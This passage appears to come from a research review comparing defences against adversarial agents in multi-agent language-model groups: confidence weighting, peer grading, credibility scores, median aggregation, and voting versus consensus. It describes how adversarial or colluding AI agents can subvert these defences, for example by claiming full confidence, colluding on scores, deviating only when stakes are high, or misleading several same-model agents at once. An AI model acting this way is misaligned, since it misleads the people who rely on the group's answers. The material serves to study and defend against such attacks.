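Researchers have tried to limit a deviator's influence by changing how agents combine their answers. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to answers from more confident agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) has each agent grade the others' answers for itself. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) gives more weight to agents that contributed to good answers in the past. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) uses separate evaluators and combines their scores with a kind of median.

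| Defence | Tested by | Group | Accuracy with the defence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Zheng and colleagues | One stronger and six weaker models | 96% on maths, 29% on safety questions | 79% and 50% with discussion alone |
| Stated confidence, when adversaries lie about it | Lee and colleagues | Four honest agents, three adversaries | 10% | 100% for honest agents before discussion |
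| Agents grade each other's answers | Lee and colleagues | Four honest agents, three adversaries | 93% | 100% for honest agents before discussion |
| Credibility from past answers | Ebrahimi and colleagues | Two honest agents, three adversaries | 75.5% on maths | 65% without credibility scores |
| Median of evaluators' scores | Jo and Park | Up to nine models that write answers | 71% | 64% or 50% under two assumed voting rules |

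The rows cannot be used to rank the defences, because the models, questions and adversaries differ. The figures in the first row are averages over seven arrangements of who could message whom.

### Confidence that an agent states itself

Zheng and colleagues report that their method works with six "Byzantine" agents out of seven, far more than the limit of one third in classical protocols. But these agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini. They had no hostile goal and stated their confidence as asked. In the jury model, they would count as honest agents with poor signals, so the result does not contradict the classical limit.

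For each task, the researchers also chose ten questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one tended to get wrong. A perfect score on ten questions is compatible with a true accuracy of 72%, and performance on questions chosen this way is weak evidence of performance on others.

The method is easy to exploit because agents can claim any level of confidence without penalty. The group picks the answer with the highest average confidence and counts supporters only to break ties. One agent that claims to be 100% sure therefore beats six that agree on another answer and claim 95%.

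Lee and colleagues tested this weakness with adversaries that repeated a weak model's answers and always claimed full confidence. In groups of seven with one adversary, six rounds of confidence weighting reduced the honest majority's accuracy to zero on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems. The four stronger agents, which ran on a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason at length, had started at 74–78%.

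A second version of Zheng and colleagues' method uses a model's internal activity, rather than the agent's claims, to estimate whether its answer is likely to be right. This version chose the correct answer to every question in every arrangement. Internal activity would be harder to fake than claims, but the group needs access to it in each member's model. Zheng and colleagues trained the estimator on ordinary right and wrong answers, so it may not recognise a deliberate lie from a model that knows the right answer.

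### Letting agents grade each other

In Lee and colleagues' own method, each agent grades its own answer and those it receives. It discards up to three answers that it grades lower than its own, then revises its answer using the rest. The group repeats this for six rounds. With one adversary, honest majorities scored 77–83% on AIME 2025. On MATH-500, a larger set of 500 problems, discussion raised the accuracy of the weaker honest agents from about 43% to 55–60% and of the stronger ones from 68% to 71–72%.

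Their strongest honest agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in any of these experiments. Four of these agents and three adversaries answered 30 problems from HMMT-25, another mathematics competition. The 93% result has a 95% confidence interval of 79–98%, and the 10% result under confidence weighting has an interval of 3–26%.

But all four honest agents had every answer right before discussion began. They were four of seven, so an immediate majority vote would have been right every time. Discussion could only lower accuracy, and the better method mainly limited the loss. It also took 91 language-model calls per problem, while an immediate vote would have taken seven.

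Discussion did help the weaker models in the MATH-500 test, so a group should not always skip it. Its benefit depends on whether agents can recognise a better answer than their own. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low grades and discard them. Their adversaries did not argue or adapt, so a GPT-5.6 Sol agent that tried to persuade the others might have done more harm.

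### Credibility earned over time

An agent can claim any level of confidence, but its credibility score in Ebrahimi and colleagues' system depends on its past contributions. Every agent starts with the same score. After each question, GPT-4o mini acts as a judge and rates the group's answer and each agent's contribution to it. An agent's score rises if it contributed to a good answer and falls if it contributed to a bad one. A trusted coordinator uses the scores when it writes the next answer.

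Most of the tests had two honest agents and three adversaries that introduced subtle errors. All five agents ran on one of three small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Adding credibility scores to the coordinator raised accuracy by 5 to 51 percentage points in almost every combination of model, task and network. Accuracy fell by 7 points in one combination, although the paper's text describes the gains as consistent.

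Credibility scores sometimes improved accuracy but still left it low. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, accuracy with the scores stayed near 31% for one to four adversaries, while methods without them never exceeded 24%. Guessing would get about 25% right, since these questions have four options.

Majority voting did better than credibility scoring on school mathematics, even though three of the five voters were adversaries. The adversaries sometimes switched to the correct answer during discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that they switched either to avoid suspicion after misleading the others or because the honest agents had persuaded them. Majority voting would not benefit in this way if most voters were adversaries that never switched.

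The judge is the system's weak point. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the small model Llama 3.2, the Qwen2.5 group's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 54%. A better judge avoids this, but they acknowledge that giving it the original task might then be simpler. Even an accurate judge would be slow to catch an agent that deviates only when the stakes are high.

### A median of scores

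The median protects a vote on a single number as long as most agents are honest. Jo and Park apply a related idea to written answers. Evaluators score each answer on five criteria, and the group combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, the winning answer was right 71 times. Jo and Park derived the figures of 64 and 50 for competing methods without running those methods. They ranked the answers and assumed that a vote on a leader's proposal would settle on one at a particular lower rank, so the comparison shows how such a vote could fail but not how often it does.

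In a separate test on one question, they added colluding evaluators to a group of eight honest ones. The colluders gave full marks to an adversary's answer and none to any other. The group still chose an honest worker's correct answer with six colluders but not with seven, even though honest evaluators outnumbered colluders eight to seven. One likely reason is that the colluders' identical scores all push the result the same way, while the honest evaluators' scores on five criteria differ and partly cancel out.

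An ordinary median of the total scores would have withstood the collusion. With seven colluders, the median for each honest answer is the lowest score that any honest evaluator gave it, while the median for the adversary's answer is the highest score that any honest evaluator gave it. Based on the scores that Jo and Park report, the two best honest answers, both correct, would have tied at 66, ahead of the adversary's at 39.

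Neither median can correct for honest evaluators misjudging answers. In the same example, a wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0 while a correct one received 55.6. The adversary's answer was also easy to spot, because the researchers had inserted advertisements into it and altered numbers. A plausible wrong answer could have scored well even without colluders.

### Voting against consensus

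A group can also choose between voting and talking until enough members agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules and three consensus rules in groups of three Llama 3 agents, with no adversary. On average, voting was 13.2 percentage points better on reasoning tasks, and consensus was 2.8 points better on knowledge tasks.

The advantage of voting came almost entirely from two of the three reasoning tasks. With Llama 3 8B, the advantage was 26.4 points on murder mysteries and 13.1 on reading comprehension, but only 0.2 on questions that require several steps of inference. The differences on knowledge tasks were about as large as the variation between runs. Adding agents slightly improved accuracy, while adding rounds of discussion before the vote tended to reduce it.

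Kaesberg and colleagues argue that consensus makes it harder for a single agent to manipulate the group or introduce an error, because several agents have to check the same answer. This may be true of honest mistakes, but a deviator can block a unanimous decision by refusing to agree. In the number game, a deviator can cause a stalemate even when the rule doesn't require its consent. Majority voting ends with a decision but lets a deviator tip close votes. Consensus is therefore safer when making no decision does less harm than making a wrong one, as with an unusual prescription, and voting is safer when delay does more harm.

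### Prompted roles and utility functions

These experiments gave deviators a fixed role, script or winning condition, so they show how much damage a deviator can do, but not how large a bribe or penalty would change its behaviour. Testing the theory of when agents deviate would require varying a deviator's stake and checking whether its vote changes at the predicted point.

A role assigned in a prompt may also be less stable than a preference. If honest agents did persuade some of Ebrahimi and colleagues' adversaries to give correct answers, those adversaries had no lasting preference for wrong ones. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* reports on a team leader that had to resist a misleading advisor. The outcome depended strongly on the leader's instructions and the task, and also on the agents' order and names. Renaming the agents changes no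 payoff, so it should not affect how a rational agent votes.

Scripted deviators avoid this instability but can't adapt to a defence, so they may do less damage than a capable model with a persistent goal would.

Honest models do not reliably play best responses either. In the stag hunt, many kept choosing an option with a payoff of zero. In Kaesberg and colleagues' groups, agents that could approve as many answers as they liked often approved all of them, and 59% of those votes ended without a decision. By contrast, the Princeton students in the swing voter experiment at least partly offset the computer's partisan votes. An equilibrium in which honest agents offset a partisan's votes or ignore some of their own signals is therefore a doubtful prediction of what a group of language models will do without explicit instructions.

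Similar models also make similar mistakes, as in Kohli's panel, which makes limits on the number of deviators less reliable. Under the bounds in the previous section, a group of seven can tolerate two deviators. But if three of its members run on the same model, one message that misleads that model could make all three deviate.
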